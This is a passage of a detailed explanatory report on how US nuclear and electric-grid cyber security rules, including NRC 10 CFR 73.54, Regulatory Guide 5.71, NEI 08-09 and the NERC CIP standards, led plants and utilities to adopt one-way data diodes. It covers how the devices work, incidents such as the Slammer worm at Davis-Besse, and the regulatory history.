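# How US nuclear and electric grid rules led plants and utilities to adopt data diodes

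## How one-way gateways work and who regulates American plants and utilities

A data diode is a device whose hardware can carry data in only one direction. Organisations install data diodes between two networks when information must pass from one to the other but nothing may come back. Armed forces and intelligence agencies put them between networks with different levels of secrecy. Industrial companies usually put them between their business network and their operational network, which monitors and controls physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and circuit breakers.

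Two sets of federal cyber security requirements, one for nuclear plants and one for the electric grid, led American plants and utilities to adopt data diodes widely after about 2009. Neither set explicitly requires an operator to buy a diode. To understand why the requirements still had that effect, it helps to know what the device does, what it doesn't do, and which agencies can impose requirements on plants and utilities.

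### A link with no return path

Ordinary fibre-optic links have a separate path for each direction. On each path, a transmitter at one end turns electrical signals into pulses of light, and a receiver at the other end turns them back. A data diode has only one of these paths. *Toward Safe Integration of Legacy SCADA Systems in the Smart Grid* (Chan and Zhou, 2022) describes the common construction for power-grid control systems, in which the builder removes the transmitter from the destination side and the matching receiver from the source side. An intruder who takes over every computer on the destination side still has no light source for sending signals back.

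The optical hardware in a data diode is cheap. In *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, Story and den Besten (2026) built a working diode from parts that cost about $70 in spring 2025. They used two media converters, small boxes that join copper network cable to fibre, and attached an optical splitter to the sender's transmit port. One output of the splitter ran to the receiving box, and the other ran back to the sender's receive port, because the equipment will not start a link unless light reaches that port. This loop carries only the sender's own signal. They covered the receiving box's transmit port with electrical tape. Commercial data diodes can cost more than $100,000, which suggests that buyers are mostly paying for something other than the optics.

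Data diodes need special software because a one-way link breaks most ordinary network programs. Many industrial applications use the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which opens a connection with a request from the client, a reply from the server and a confirmation from the client. The server's reply can't cross back over a diode, so the connection never opens. Even if it did, the sender would resend unacknowledged data and eventually drop the connection. Programs that send data over a diode therefore use a simpler protocol, UDP, which sends packets without setting up a connection or waiting for an answer. Even with UDP, a computer on a local network normally sends a query to learn its destination's hardware address, and no answer can return over a diode. Story and den Besten had to enter the address by hand for some of the programs they tried.

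### Proxies, copies and lost packets

A unidirectional gateway is a data diode plus software on each side that copies servers and protocols across the one-way link. In Chan and Zhou's description, a control device opens a TCP connection to a proxy on its own side of the link. The proxy completes TCP's three-message handshake and sends the acknowledgements itself, then passes the data to a second program, which repacks it for the one-way link and may add encryption and error correction. On the far side, matching software unpacks the data, and another proxy, acting as the client, opens a new TCP connection to the destination server. Any reply from the server stops at this second proxy.

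The control device and the destination server each have a normal two-way connection to a nearby proxy, and a one-way link joins the two proxies. An acknowledgement that reaches the control device shows only that the nearest proxy has received the data. If data are lost on the one-way link, the device cannot detect the loss.

Plants use this arrangement mainly to copy a historian, a database of time-stamped measurements such as temperatures, pressures and flows. Gateway software on the operational side reads new values from the original historian and sends them across. Software on the business side writes them into a second historian. Engineers, accountants and outside contractors query that copy, so their queries never reach the original. Waterfall Security, a vendor, says its gateways also replicate SQL databases and two common industrial protocols, Modbus and OPC.

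Since the receiving side cannot request a missing packet, the sender has to make up for losses in advance. Story and den Besten measured these losses by sending one gigabit of random data at a time between two small Linux computers, 10,000 times for each combination of settings, and comparing checksums of the data sent and received. In their baseline tests, 99.99% of the loss was unrelated to the fibre. The receiving program was too slow to empty its buffer, a small area of memory where packets wait, so packets that arrived when it was full were lost in clusters. Slowing the sender did not always help. When a single thread of the receiving program had to read packets and write out the results, 99.6% of transfers succeeded at full speed and only 33% at 500 megabits per second.

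Software usually handles lost packets in one of two ways. Forward error correction adds extra packets, computed from the data, that the receiving side can use to rebuild missing ones. Lidi, a program from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, uses this method. With its default of 2% extra data, it completed 99.29% of 10,000 test transfers. With 50% extra, it completed all of them, in 1.61 seconds on average. The cruder method is to send everything twice. Story and den Besten's own program, pydiode, sends a block of 100 packets and then repeats it, so a cluster of losses rarely includes both copies of the same packet. It also completed all 10,000 transfers, in 2.35 seconds on average. Netcat, a basic utility with neither protection, completed 93.89%. Pydiode ends each transfer with a digest, a short fingerprint of the data, which lets the receiving side detect a failure. Reporting the failure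 to the sender still takes a person or another channel.

These are good results for $70 of hardware, but the test was short. 10,000 transfers at 2.35 seconds each come to about six and a half hours, while a plant streams measurements for years. When Story and den Besten ran longer tests on Mac minis, the computers themselves crashed after 35, 48 and 71 hours. Vendors publish no reliability figures, so it is hard to know whether the expensive products do better.

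### Compared with a firewall

The usual alternative is a firewall, a device that inspects traffic and applies rules about what may pass. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (Stouffer, Pease and colleagues, 2023), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes firewalls as very flexible and as typically the main protection for control equipment. The flexibility comes from rules that people write, and people get them wrong. Stouffer and colleagues single out rules for outbound traffic, which vary a good deal in practice, and advise operators to make them as strict as the inbound ones. They do so because a firewall set to "outbound only" still admits data. Once a connection is opened from inside the operational network, it runs both ways, and whatever the outside server sends in reply comes back through it.

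An attacker who finds a flaw in a firewall's software could rewrite its rules, even if they were set correctly. For this reason, Story and den Besten do not count a firewall as a data diode, however its owner configures it. They add that AI is speeding up the discovery of previously unknown flaws, which makes this a more common worry than it was when the first plants bought diodes.

A unidirectional gateway has settings to get wrong too. An administrator can copy the wrong database, send more data than the business side should see, set the wrong transmission rate, or fail to notice for a week that the copied historian has stopped updating. Chan and Zhou write that diodes seldom need patching. That is fair for the optical hardware, but the proxies on either side need patching like any other software. The important difference is that a bad setting on a gateway can lose or expose data but cannot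 create a path for commands into the operational network, because the gateway lacks the hardware for one.

A diode protects only the link it is installed on. A technician who carries a laptop or thumb drive into the control room bypasses it, as does any second connection. Story and den Besten's test bench is an example. Besides the diode, an ordinary Ethernet cable joined the two computers so that one could control the other, and both were connected to the campus network. Only the software configuration kept the test traffic on the one-way link. That is harmless in a laboratory, but in a plant the extra cable would cancel the diode's protection. Real second links may be less visible. In 2000, a rejected job applicant in Maroochy Shire, Australia, used a radio transmitter to break into the controls of a sewage system on as many as 46 occasions, and released about 264,000 gallons of raw sewage.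 Stouffer and colleagues include the case in their list of incidents, and also warn about remote sites where little more than a padlock protects the network equipment.

A diode also doesn't help if the equipment behind it arrives with malicious code already installed, or if somebody tampers with the diode. Nor does it protect the business network. When ransomware infected Colonial Pipeline's business computers in May 2021, there was no evidence that it had directly affected the control systems, but the company still shut down more than 5,500 miles of pipeline to contain the damage.

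### Which way the link points

The same hardware serves two opposite purposes, depending on which side holds the transmitter.

In the older, military use, the link points inward, so data can enter the secret network from a less secret one but cannot leave. Story and den Besten connect this to the Bell-LaPadula model, a 1973 formal account of secrecy: if information cannot leave a system, its secrets stay secret even when an attacker controls the system. The attacker may get malicious software in, perhaps inside an innocent-looking file, but the software cannot send anything out over that link.

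Plants and utilities install the device in the opposite direction, so that data can only flow out. This arrangement matches the Biba model, which concerns integrity, or protection from improper change. Less trusted systems cannot corrupt a trusted system if it cannot receive anything from them. Integrity matters most for a control system because someone who can send commands may do far more harm than someone who can only read a turbine's temperature. In December 2015, attackers remotely operated circuit breakers at more than 50 Ukrainian substations and cut power to over 225,000 customers.

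Neither arrangement provides the other's benefit. An outward link does not keep data secret, and malicious software that got in on a thumb drive could use it to send out whatever it found. Stouffer and colleagues list theft of operational information among the threats to industrial systems, but operators who choose an outward diode have decided that commands from outside worry them more than leaks.

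The choice also limits where a diode can be used. A grid control centre has to receive measurements from distant substations and send commands back, and a one-way link cannot do both. Chan and Zhou call diodes too restrictive for some uses for this reason. If a diode only lets data out, people have to relay any decision the business side makes from that data to the control system by telephone or in person. Some designers have proposed adding a reverse channel, but Chan and Zhou doubt that the result would keep its advantage over a firewall. Diodes suit power stations better because the operators work on site and people elsewhere mostly want to read the station's data.

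Nuclear plants fit that description well. *Cybersecurity*, a public page from the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, describes hardware isolation through which data in the plant "only goes one way: out." The page is publicity, and its claim about hardware isolation covers only safety and security systems. It lists controls on thumb drives and laptops as a separate protection, which is consistent with the fact that a diode can block inbound network traffic but not malware carried in on portable devices.

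### The regulators

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses and inspects each civilian nuclear plant individually. Its cyber security rule, section 73.54 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR 73.54), requires a programme that provides "high assurance" that a plant's digital computers, communication systems and networks are protected. The rule covers systems for safety, security and emergency preparedness, and the equipment that supports them.

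The NRC's *Backgrounder on Cyber Security* describes how the agency oversees cyber security at nuclear plants. The company that holds a plant's licence writes a cyber security plan that includes any features specific to the site. NRC staff review the plan, and if it meets the requirements, the agency approves it and issues a safety evaluation report. Inspectors then visit to check whether the plant is following its plan.

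Regulation of the grid is less direct and goes through an industry-based body. Under section 215 of the Federal Power Act, added in 2005, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) certifies an organisation to write reliability standards, and it chose the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC). According to FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), the statute requires this organisation to be independent of the companies that own and run the power system, but also to give them and other interested parties "fair stakeholder representation". Utilities therefore help draft the standards they must follow.

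NERC writes the standards, but they take effect in the United States only if FERC approves them. FERC can also send a proposed standard back, or direct NERC to write a new one or revise an old one. The cyber security standards are called the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. NERC delegates part of the enforcement to six regional bodies, whose auditors check whether each utility complies. The 2005 law allows penalties of up to $1 million per day for each violation, according to FERC. In 2019, NERC fined one energy company $10 million for cyber security violations between 2015 and 2018.

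A nuclear plant is also a power station, so both nuclear and grid rules apply on its site. The turbine, generator and other equipment outside the reactor systems are called the balance of plant, and some of this equipment once fell under FERC's cyber security rules. In October 2010 the NRC's commissioners decided that 10 CFR 73.54 covers any of it with a connection to radiological health and safety. The NRC's *Establishing Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants Licensed*, a later regulatory guide, records that digital equipment moved from FERC's rules to the NRC's as a result, and that plants revised their plans to include it. The NRC and NERC also signed a memorandum in 2010 to divide inspections and enforcement between them.

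### Rules, guidance and licence conditions

Rules, guidance and licence conditions all affect what a nuclear plant does, but they differ in legal force. A rule, such as 10 CFR 73.54, is law for every plant it covers. The NRC normally has to publish a proposed rule and take public comments before it can adopt or change one. Guidance describes a method that the NRC staff will accept for meeting a rule. The main example is Regulatory Guide 5.71, from January 2010, and NEI wrote an industry counterpart that the NRC also accepts. A plant may use another method if it can persuade the NRC that the method meets the rule. A licence condition binds one plant. Once the NRC has approved a plant's cyber security plan and made it part of the operating licence, the company has to do what the plan describes, including anything copied from the guidance.

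A statement in a regulatory guide is not binding by itself, but it can become enforceable at a particular plant when the plant's owner adopts it in a plan. Writers on the subject often blur this distinction between guidance and regulation. Story and den Besten, for example, state that the NRC's "regulations" mention data diodes frequently, but the documents they cite include a regulatory guide, a draft guide for nuclear fuel facilities and the transcript of an advisory committee's meeting, none of which is a regulation.

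In June 2026 the NRC proposed moving some material the other way, from rule to guidance. The present rule on physical security requires at least ten armed responders at a plant. *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) would delete that number and let each plant work out how many it needs. It would also move detailed requirements on access to different parts of a site into guidance as "voluntary considerations". A plant's existing commitments would still bind it until it amended its plan under 10 CFR 50.54(p), which allows changes without prior NRC approval as long as they do not make the plan less effective.

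Grid companies have no equivalent of the approved plan. They hold no licence from NERC and do not submit their cyber security arrangements for approval in advance. Each utility decides what the standard requires of its equipment and defends that interpretation to auditors. Its obligations therefore depend heavily on the standard's definitions. Many CIP requirements apply only to equipment with "external routable connectivity", roughly a two-way network connection to the outside, which a data diode removes.

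## 2002 to 2010: security orders become binding cyber rules

In the early 2000s, most cyber security requirements for American nuclear plants and utilities were secret or voluntary. The NRC sent nuclear plants confidential orders, and the plants later agreed among themselves to follow an industry programme. Utilities certified their own compliance with provisions that no regulator enforced. By the end of 2010, both industries had published, binding rules, and the regulators had settled which rules covered the parts of a nuclear plant outside the reactor systems.

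### The orders after September 11

On 25 February 2002 the NRC issued an order, EA-02-026, imposing interim security measures on all 104 commercial nuclear plants. The NRC (2002) announced the next day that some of the measures formalised steps plants had already taken on its advice. The measures are listed in an attachment that the NRC withholds as safeguards information, a category of sensitive security material. But the NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Facilities* (2010), usually called Regulatory Guide 5.71, records that the order directed plants to address "certain cyber security vulnerabilities".

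A second order, EA-03-086, followed on 29 April 2003. It changed each plant's licence to require compliance with a revised design basis threat, the NRC's description of the attackers a plant must be able to defend against. The revision added characteristics of cyber attacks, and the NRC withholds those details too. In 2007 the agency put similar requirements into its general regulations and added a cyber threat to the published description. Both orders were binding, but the public record doesn't show whether either mentioned one-way links.

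### The worm at Davis-Besse

Between the two orders, on 25 January 2003, the Slammer worm got into the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Slammer exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SQL Server 2000 database software. It sent 376-byte UDP packets to random addresses, and any vulnerable server that received one began sending out copies of the worm. The official account is the NRC's *Potential Vulnerability of Plant Computer Network to Worm Infection* (2003), a notice to all operating plants.

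FirstEnergy, the plant's owner, protected its corporate network with a firewall that blocked the port Slammer used. But a consultant who supplied software to the company had a T1 line, a leased digital circuit, that connected to the corporate network behind the firewall. The worm infected the consultant's server and spread over this line to the corporate network. From there it reached the plant network, where its traffic soon stopped the computers from communicating with each other.

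The plant's Safety Parameter Display System was down by 4:50 p.m. and stayed down for 4 hours and 50 minutes. The plant process computer went down at 5:13 p.m. for 6 hours and 9 minutes. According to CBS News, operators use both to monitor pressure and temperature during accidents, but neither formally counts as safety equipment. The reactor had been shut down since February 2002, when workers found a hole in the steel cap over the reactor vessel. The NRC did not consider the event significant, because the plant's control and protection functions kept working.

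The February 2002 order had alerted plants to outside connections that bypass network protections, and the T1 line was one of these. FirstEnergy's IT staff had dealt with the order without telling the plant's computer engineers what they were doing. The engineers also did not know that Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months earlier.

Slammer needed no reply from the computers it infected, so it would have crossed a one-way link pointing into the plant as easily as an ordinary cable. A link pointing outward would have stopped it, however many forgotten lines ran into the corporate network, as long as the plant network had no other connection. FirstEnergy instead installed a firewall between the plant and corporate networks and required staff to document every external connection and review security patches.

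In its press release on the Davis-Besse incident, the NRC (2003) said that its regulations already required safety-related systems to be isolated or to have "send-only" communication with other systems. The two computers that failed at the plant were not safety-related.

In October 2003, Representative Edward Markey of Massachusetts wrote to the chairman of the NRC, who had told him that FirstEnergy had not violated any requirement. Markey asked whether the requirements were inadequate if a worm could get past a firewall and disable monitoring systems without any violation. He also asked whether the NRC would require every connection to a plant to go through a firewall, and whether the guidelines it was developing with NEI would be binding.

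### The voluntary programme

The guidelines that followed were not binding. In October 2004 the NRC published NUREG/CR-6847, a method for plants to assess their own cyber security. NEI drew on it to write an industry programme, NEI 04-04. Under the programme, each plant analysed its digital equipment for vulnerabilities, then planned and carried out fixes. In December 2005 the NRC staff told NEI that NEI 04-04 was an acceptable basis for an interim programme. According to NEI, every nuclear plant had put it in place by 1 May 2008.

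That is a high rate of adoption for something voluntary, and plants got several years of practice before they had to write plans for approval. But the NRC still had little to enforce. When the agency later published guidance for its binding rule, it stated that following NUREG/CR-6847 would not be enough to comply.

### What 10 CFR 73.54 requires

The NRC first proposed binding cyber requirements in October 2006, as one paragraph of its rule on physical security. It later moved them into a separate section. The NRC's *Protection of Digital Computer and Communication Systems and Networks* (2021), a decision on a petition to narrow the rule, explains that the agency did so because cyber security needs technical expertise that security personnel may not have, and because a separate section would be easier to extend to other kinds of facility. The NRC published the final text on 27 March 2009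 in *Power Reactor Security Requirements*, which took effect on 26 May.

The rule's current text is in eCFR's *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*, part of the government's online edition of federal regulations. The main duty, in paragraph (a), requires a plant to provide "high assurance" of protection against attacks "up to and including the design basis threat", so a plant does not have to prepare for an attacker stronger than the one the NRC describes. "High assurance" is also less strict than it sounds, because the NRC's current inspection procedure for the rule treats it as equivalent to "reasonable assurance of adequate protection".

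The duty covers safety, security and emergency preparedness functions. Safety includes both "safety-related" and "important-to-safety" functions, and emergency preparedness includes offsite communications. Support systems and equipment are covered only if compromising them would harm one of these functions.

Plants must protect these systems from attacks that would damage the integrity or confidentiality of data or software, deny access to systems or data, or disrupt operation. An outward-pointing diode does not protect confidentiality, so a plant could not meet even this requirement with a diode alone.

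Paragraph (b) requires the plant to analyse its systems and identify which assets need protection. The NRC chose not to supply a list. It explained in its 2021 decision that whether a fax machine or a calibration device matters to safety depends on how each site uses it, and that the plant is well placed to judge. Paragraph (b) also makes the cyber security programme part of the plant's physical protection programme, which includes its guards and fences.

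Paragraph (c) requires the plant's programme to apply security controls to the assets it has identified, limit the effects of an attack, and ensure that the assets keep working. The programme must also maintain "defense-in-depth", meaning several layers of protection, to detect, respond to and recover from attacks. A diode again meets only part of these requirements, since it can't detect an intruder or restore a damaged computer.

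Paragraph (d) adds management duties, such as training staff and contractors and evaluating any change to a protected asset before making it. For example, a plant must consider the security effects before connecting a new data server to a control network. Such a review might have caught the T1 line at Davis-Besse, if anyone had considered a line into the corporate network a change to the plant.

Paragraph (e) requires a written cyber security plan. The plan must describe how the plant will meet the rule under the conditions at its site, and how it will detect attacks, limit their consequences, correct exploited vulnerabilities and restore affected systems. Operating plants had to submit their plans, with a proposed schedule, by 23 November 2009. Plants do not submit the detailed procedures and site analyses behind a plan to the NRC for approval, but inspectors may examine them under paragraph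 (f). The last two paragraphs cover periodic reviews and record-keeping.

The March 2009 rule sets out the result the NRC expected but gives companies almost no guidance on what to buy. It does not mention data diodes, firewalls or any other device, or the direction of data flow, and it does not require a boundary between the plant and business networks.

*The Nuclear Regulatory Commission Cyber Security Roadmap* (Wiggins, 2012) reports that every operating plant met the November deadline for its plan. The NRC eventually approved all the plans, which made their specifics enforceable as licence conditions. The final guidance on what a plan should contain, including one-way boundaries, did not come out until 2010, after the deadline.

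### Order 706 and the gap inside nuclear plants

The grid got its binding rules slightly earlier, in January 2008, when FERC issued Order 706. The order approved eight CIP standards, CIP-002-1 to CIP-009-1, and made them mandatory for the owners and operators they covered. FERC also directed NERC to modify the standards to address specific concerns.

Each standard exempted "facilities regulated by the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission", seemingly to avoid regulating nuclear plants twice. At a joint meeting of the two commissions in April 2008, NRC staff said that the agency's planned cyber rule would not cover "power continuity systems", the equipment that keeps electricity flowing but has no direct role in reactor safety, security or emergency response. If "facility" meant the whole plant, as it usually does in the nuclear industry, the grid standards would not cover this equipment either.

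FERC proposed to close the gap, and 23 parties commented, 17 of them owners or operators of nuclear plants. Most of the industry argued that there was no gap. FERC (2009) responded in Order 706-B on 19 March 2009, eight days before the NRC published its rule.

NEI first argued that its voluntary programme already covered the equipment in question, out to the first circuit breaker beyond the main transformer. It said the industry had bound itself to the programme, and that NRC inspectors could act when a plant failed to meet a self-imposed standard. FERC called the programme commendable but voluntary. No NRC order had required it, and the NRC's staff had endorsed it only as "an acceptable method". The staff also said the NRC could not enforce it for equipment unrelated to safety, security or emergency preparedness. In FERC's view, a contract with a trade association could not replace a regulation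 backed by penalties.

NEI also relied on the NRC's Maintenance Rule, which requires plants to monitor the maintenance of certain equipment, including anything whose failure could cause a scram, or sudden reactor shutdown. FERC replied that the NRC had considered applying that rule to the whole balance of plant but chose a narrower scope.

The dispute that mattered most later was over the support systems clause in 10 CFR 73.54. NEI claimed that "few, if any" systems in a typical plant served only to keep power flowing, and that the new rule would cover most systems because their failure could cause a scram. FERC cited statements by NRC staff and read the clause as covering only some non-safety equipment. The evidence in March 2009 better supported FERC's reading, because the NRC, which was responsible for the rule, had said publicly that it did not cover the rest.

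Some companies also worried that the two regulators would impose contradictory requirements. FERC considered this speculative, since nobody had pointed to an actual conflict between the two sets of rules. It decided that all balance-of-plant equipment would fall under the CIP standards by default. A plant operator could ask NERC for an exception if it believed the NRC's rule covered a particular piece of equipment.

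### How the NRC ended up with the whole plant

Applying that decision required sorting the equipment at every nuclear plant. FERC's *Order Addressing Compliance Filing and Approving Implementation Plan* (March 2010) describes the process. NERC and the NRC had signed a memorandum on 30 December 2009 to coordinate their roles. NERC would hold regional workshops and then send each plant a "bright-line" survey asking it to identify all of its systems with digital equipment. Plants had 30 days to return the survey. NERC would check the answers, visiting sites if necessary, and the two bodies would then decide which rules applied to which equipment.

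Exelon, one of the plant owners, was concerned that the case for exempting some equipment from the grid standards might not be clear until plants had finished working out which assets were critical under the NRC's rule. FERC left such details to NERC and the NRC.

In the survey, the plants had determined by October 2010 that all of their balance-of-plant systems were subject to the NRC's rule, according to *NERC Submits Status Report regarding Nuclear Balance-of-Plant Systems* (2010), a note by the law firm Balch & Bingham on NERC's report to FERC. The plants were not neutral, since most of their owners had argued in 2008 for a single regulator. The NRC had yet to confirm their answers.

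It came on 21 October, when the commissioners decided to apply the rule to balance-of-plant equipment that has a connection to radiological health and safety. *Staff Requirements*, a memorandum by the NRC's secretary (Vietti-Cook, 2010), records that the commissioners expected this to improve both nuclear safety and regulatory efficiency. In November the staff explained that equipment had this connection if compromising it could directly or indirectly affect reactivity, which governs the rate of the nuclear chain reaction. This was close to what NEI had argued two years earlier.

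On 26 November the NRC told NERC by letter that no balance-of-plant equipment would remain under the CIP standards, as Balch & Bingham's *NRC Issues Letter to NERC Regarding CIP Standards and Nuclear Balance of Plant* (2010) reports. Those standards had never become enforceable for this equipment. Under the schedule FERC approved in March 2010, even the first step, a list of critical assets, was not due until 2011.

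The industry got the single regulator it wanted, but on stricter terms than those in NEI 04-04. Plants now had to include turbine and generator controls in the plans that the NRC approved and could enforce. When plants later put equipment behind one-way boundaries under those plans, they had to consider systems well beyond the reactor.

### Two ways of writing a rule

The NRC's rule sets an outcome and leaves the method to the plant. *Cyber Security* (Lee, 2010), a presentation by an NRC staff member, describes the rule as "High-level, Performance-Based, Programmatic". Under the first CIP standards, by contrast, a company used CIP-002-1 to identify its critical assets and the critical cyber assets associated with them, and the detailed requirements in the other standards applied to the equipment on that list. FERC cited this limit in Order 706-B to reassure nuclear plants that falling under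 the CIP standards did not mean every device had to meet every requirement.

An outcome rule makes it hard for a company to tell when it has done enough. Many nuclear plants responded by applying the rule to more equipment than they needed to. In 2014 NEI petitioned the NRC to narrow the rule, complaining that plants were protecting hundreds or thousands of digital assets, most of them with no direct relationship to sabotage. It also objected to the 2010 decision on the balance of plant, although it had argued in 2008 that the NRC's rules already covered that equipment. The NRC denied the petition in 2021 but admitted that plants had identified far more critical assets than it had expected and that its 2009 analysis had underestimated the cost.

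A company unsure how much protection is enough has good reason to choose something easy to justify to an inspector. Firewall rules can run to many pages, and an inspector may question any of them. It is much simpler to explain that a link has no hardware for carrying data back into the plant. This probably made diodes attractive to nuclear operators even before the guidance recommended them, though diodes earned no special credit under the rule itself.

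A company with a list of requirements knows more precisely what it must do, but whether the requirements apply depends heavily on definitions. The gap at nuclear plants came from the word "facilities" in an exemption. Companies also have a reason to rearrange their equipment so that a device no longer meets the definition, because this can cost less than complying with the requirements. Utilities soon found that installing a diode could take some of their equipment outside the definition.

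The NRC's rule was also easier to change than NERC's standards. The NRC's commissioners extended their rule to the balance of plant with a short memorandum, without amending its text. NERC needed public comments and industry ballots just to set a timetable for nuclear plants to adopt the next versions of the CIP standards. NERC's *Project 2010-09 Cyber Security Order 706B Nuclear Plant Implementation Plan* (2010) shows that this took from February to August 2010. After the NRC's letter less than four months later, the timetable no longer applied to any equipment.

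## 2010: NRC and industry guidance puts one-way boundaries into plant security plans

Two documents from early 2010 gave nuclear plants a method for meeting 10 CFR 73.54. In January, the NRC issued Regulatory Guide 5.71, which describes a plant network divided into nested levels, with data flowing only outward from the most protected ones. In April, NEI finished Revision 6 of NEI 08-09, a template for plants' cyber security plans. Neither document was binding, but plants copied the wording into plans that the NRC could enforce.

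### The NRC's nested levels

Under Regulatory Guide 5.71, a plant first identifies its critical systems, then its critical digital assets, which are the digital devices whose compromise could harm safety, security or emergency functions. These assets include devices that support or protect a critical system and devices that only offer a path to one. Staff then trace the cables from each asset to their endpoints, on foot if possible, and resolve any connection missing from the drawings.

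Next, the plant assigns each asset to a defensive level. The NRC's example has five concentric levels that roughly match a plant's physical areas. From the centre outward, these areas are the vital area, the protected area, the land the owner controls, the corporate area and the public area. Level 4 is the most protected. The match is only conceptual, so a device's level need not correspond to the area it is in.

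Section C.3.2.1 of the guide lists the features of an acceptable design. Equipment for safety and security functions belongs at Level 4, along with any support system whose compromise would harm those functions. Data may flow only one way from Level 4 to Level 3 and from Level 3 to Level 2. A device at a lower level may not start communication with a device at a higher level. Data may cross between levels only through a device that enforces the security policy. An appendix adds that equipment for collecting data, such as a historian, belongs at Level 3 or above.

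These features alone might not require a diode, because an engineer could argue that a firewall set to "outbound only" also gives one-way flow. Two controls in the guide's appendices make that argument difficult. One calls for "one-way data flows using hardware mechanisms". The other forbids any information from passing directly from a lower level to Level 4, "including handshaking protocols". A firewall that lets Level 4 open an ordinary TCP connection to Level 3 doesn't meet the second control, because the server's reply has to come back through the firewall. A diode does meet it, because it carries no traffic back to Level 4.

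NRC staff ranked digital isolation, in which an asset has no communication path to any other digital device, above a diode. They called it the most secure way to meet many of the rule's requirements and preferred it "whenever feasible". But an isolated controller cannot send readings to a data historian, so a one-way link is the most protective option for a plant that wants live data from its equipment.

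A nuclear plant that installed a diode still had to protect all the equipment behind it, whereas an electric utility could avoid many of the grid requirements by installing one. The guide treats a device behind a one-way boundary as indirectly connected, like an air-gapped device that people reach with a thumb drive. Because 10 CFR 73.54 does not distinguish between standalone and connected systems, NRC staff told plants to protect both with the same diligence.

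Plants also need to bring some things in, such as software updates. The guide permits this through a documented process that checks for known malicious code and is at least as trustworthy as the device receiving the update. In practice, someone has to carry the update past the diode, so protection then depends on how well people follow the procedure.

### The industry template and its three questions

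NEI 08-09 is the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Cyber Security Plan for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2010). It lists 22 contributors, 20 of them from power companies, including one from FirstEnergy, the owner of Davis-Besse. The NRC gave input and guidance.

Most of the template is finished text, which NEI advised plants not to change. Section 4.3, on network design, has a blank for each plant to fill with a description that answers three questions:

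1. Which level or levels hold the safety and security assets?
2. What are the boundaries between levels, and what rules govern the flow of data across them?
3. How does the plant enforce those rules?

The NRC's own template, an appendix to Regulatory Guide 5.71, has no such blank. A company that used it committed to the guide's defensive model, with one-way flow at both inner boundaries, rather than proposing its own design as NEI's template allowed.

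NEI supplied two hypothetical examples of what to write. Both have four levels, with safety assets at Level 4 and security assets at Levels 4 and 3. Both use "deterministic device" to mean a data diode or an air gap, a boundary whose construction fixes the direction of flow.

In Example 1, one or more deterministic devices separate Level 3 from Level 2, so everything at Levels 3 and 4 is behind a diode or an air gap. Only a firewall separates Level 4 from Level 3, with an intrusion detection system that monitors the network for signs of attack.

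In Example 2, the boundaries separate types of equipment. Deterministic devices isolate the safety assets from all other critical digital assets. Security assets, such as the computers that run alarms and door locks, have a boundary governed by firewall rules. Assets at the same level may not share a network.

The examples came out of an exchange between NEI and the NRC. NEI submitted Revision 3 of the template in September 2009, and NRC staff replied with requests for additional information, or RAIs. NEI answered in March 2010 and then sent clarifications (Nuclear Energy Institute, *Responses*). To resolve the first open issue, the defensive strategy, NEI proposed the three questions and early versions of both examples. In April, an NEI director sent the NRC further answers (Roe (2010), in *Industry Supplemental Responses to NRC Draft RAIs on NEI 08-09*).

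Example 1 became stricter between that draft and Revision 6. The draft placed some security assets at Level 2, outside the diode, and the final version moved them all to Levels 3 and 4. The draft required the firewall between Levels 4 and 3 to meet only a general control on information flow, and the final version added a detailed list of firewall conditions.

Even so, Example 1 is weaker than the NRC's design, which has one-way flow at both boundaries. Some of NEI's other controls are also looser. The NRC's version prevents remote access to assets at the highest level, while NEI's "controls/restricts" it. The NRC prohibits lower-level devices from starting communication with higher-level ones, but NEI allows direct communication upward if the plant can explain why a compromise of the link would not degrade the higher-level equipment.

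NRC staff nevertheless accepted the template and later described the two documents as comparable. Most of their contents are, since both adapt the same federal catalogue of security controls. They are less similar on the boundary between Levels 4 and 3, where one document has a rule that implies a hardware device and the other gives a firewall as an example.

NEI included the examples to show how much detail a plan needed, and did not recommend either design. But every company had to fill in the blank, and the only two examples both put safety equipment behind a diode or an air gap. A company would probably start from one of them. A plant that used one and wanted live data in its offices needed at least one diode.

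### One line for a diode, 21 conditions for a firewall

A plant that chooses a firewall has to explain more in response to NEI's third question than one that chooses a data diode. Under the template, the description of a diode can be brief, such as "data flow is enforced between levels 3 and 4 using a data diode". For a firewall, the plan has to include the criteria the device will apply. Section 6 of the template's Appendix E lists 21 of these criteria and exempts data diodes from them.

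The conditions require the firewall to block all traffic that the plant has not authorised, filter by protocol, source and destination, and refuse commands from the networks it connects. It must also log accepted and rejected connections, send the logs to a central server, and keep its clock synchronised with the plant's equipment so that staff can reconstruct the order of events. Trained staff must review the logs, update the firewall every 92 days, and test it again whenever someone changes its rules. Another part of the template lets a plant extend an interval by a quarter to fit around operations, so 92 days can become 115.

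The list also includes the handshaking ban. Read literally, the ban rules out any TCP connection that runs directly through the firewall from a higher level to a lower one. The plant would need a proxy, which would add much of the complexity of a unidirectional gateway, but software would still control what could come back.

The difference in paperwork is smaller than it may seem, because a plan can cover all 21 conditions in a single sentence that cites Appendix E, as Example 1 does. Most of the burden comes after approval, when the company has to keep meeting each condition and show inspectors that it has done so. A firewall that protects a critical system also fits the definition of a critical digital asset, so the plant has to assess it like any other.

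The same section of Appendix E has a shorter list of conditions for all boundary devices, including diodes. It covers physical and logical hardening, secure management, logging and alerts, and the ability to stop malicious software from moving between levels. Boundary devices must also do more than stateful inspection, the process of checking whether a packet belongs to a connection the firewall has already allowed. Optical hardware can do none of this, so the software on either side of the link or a separate device must do it.

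Neither the NRC nor NEI estimated how much staff time a diode would save. At a single boundary, the savings may not have covered the price of a commercial diode.

### Following a temperature reading

These designs are easier to compare by following one measurement. Suppose a sensor measures the temperature of a turbine bearing, and an engineer in an office wants to follow it over the day. The turbine's control computer is at Level 4 because its failure could affect reactivity. A historian at Level 3 stores the readings, and the engineer's computer is at Level 2.

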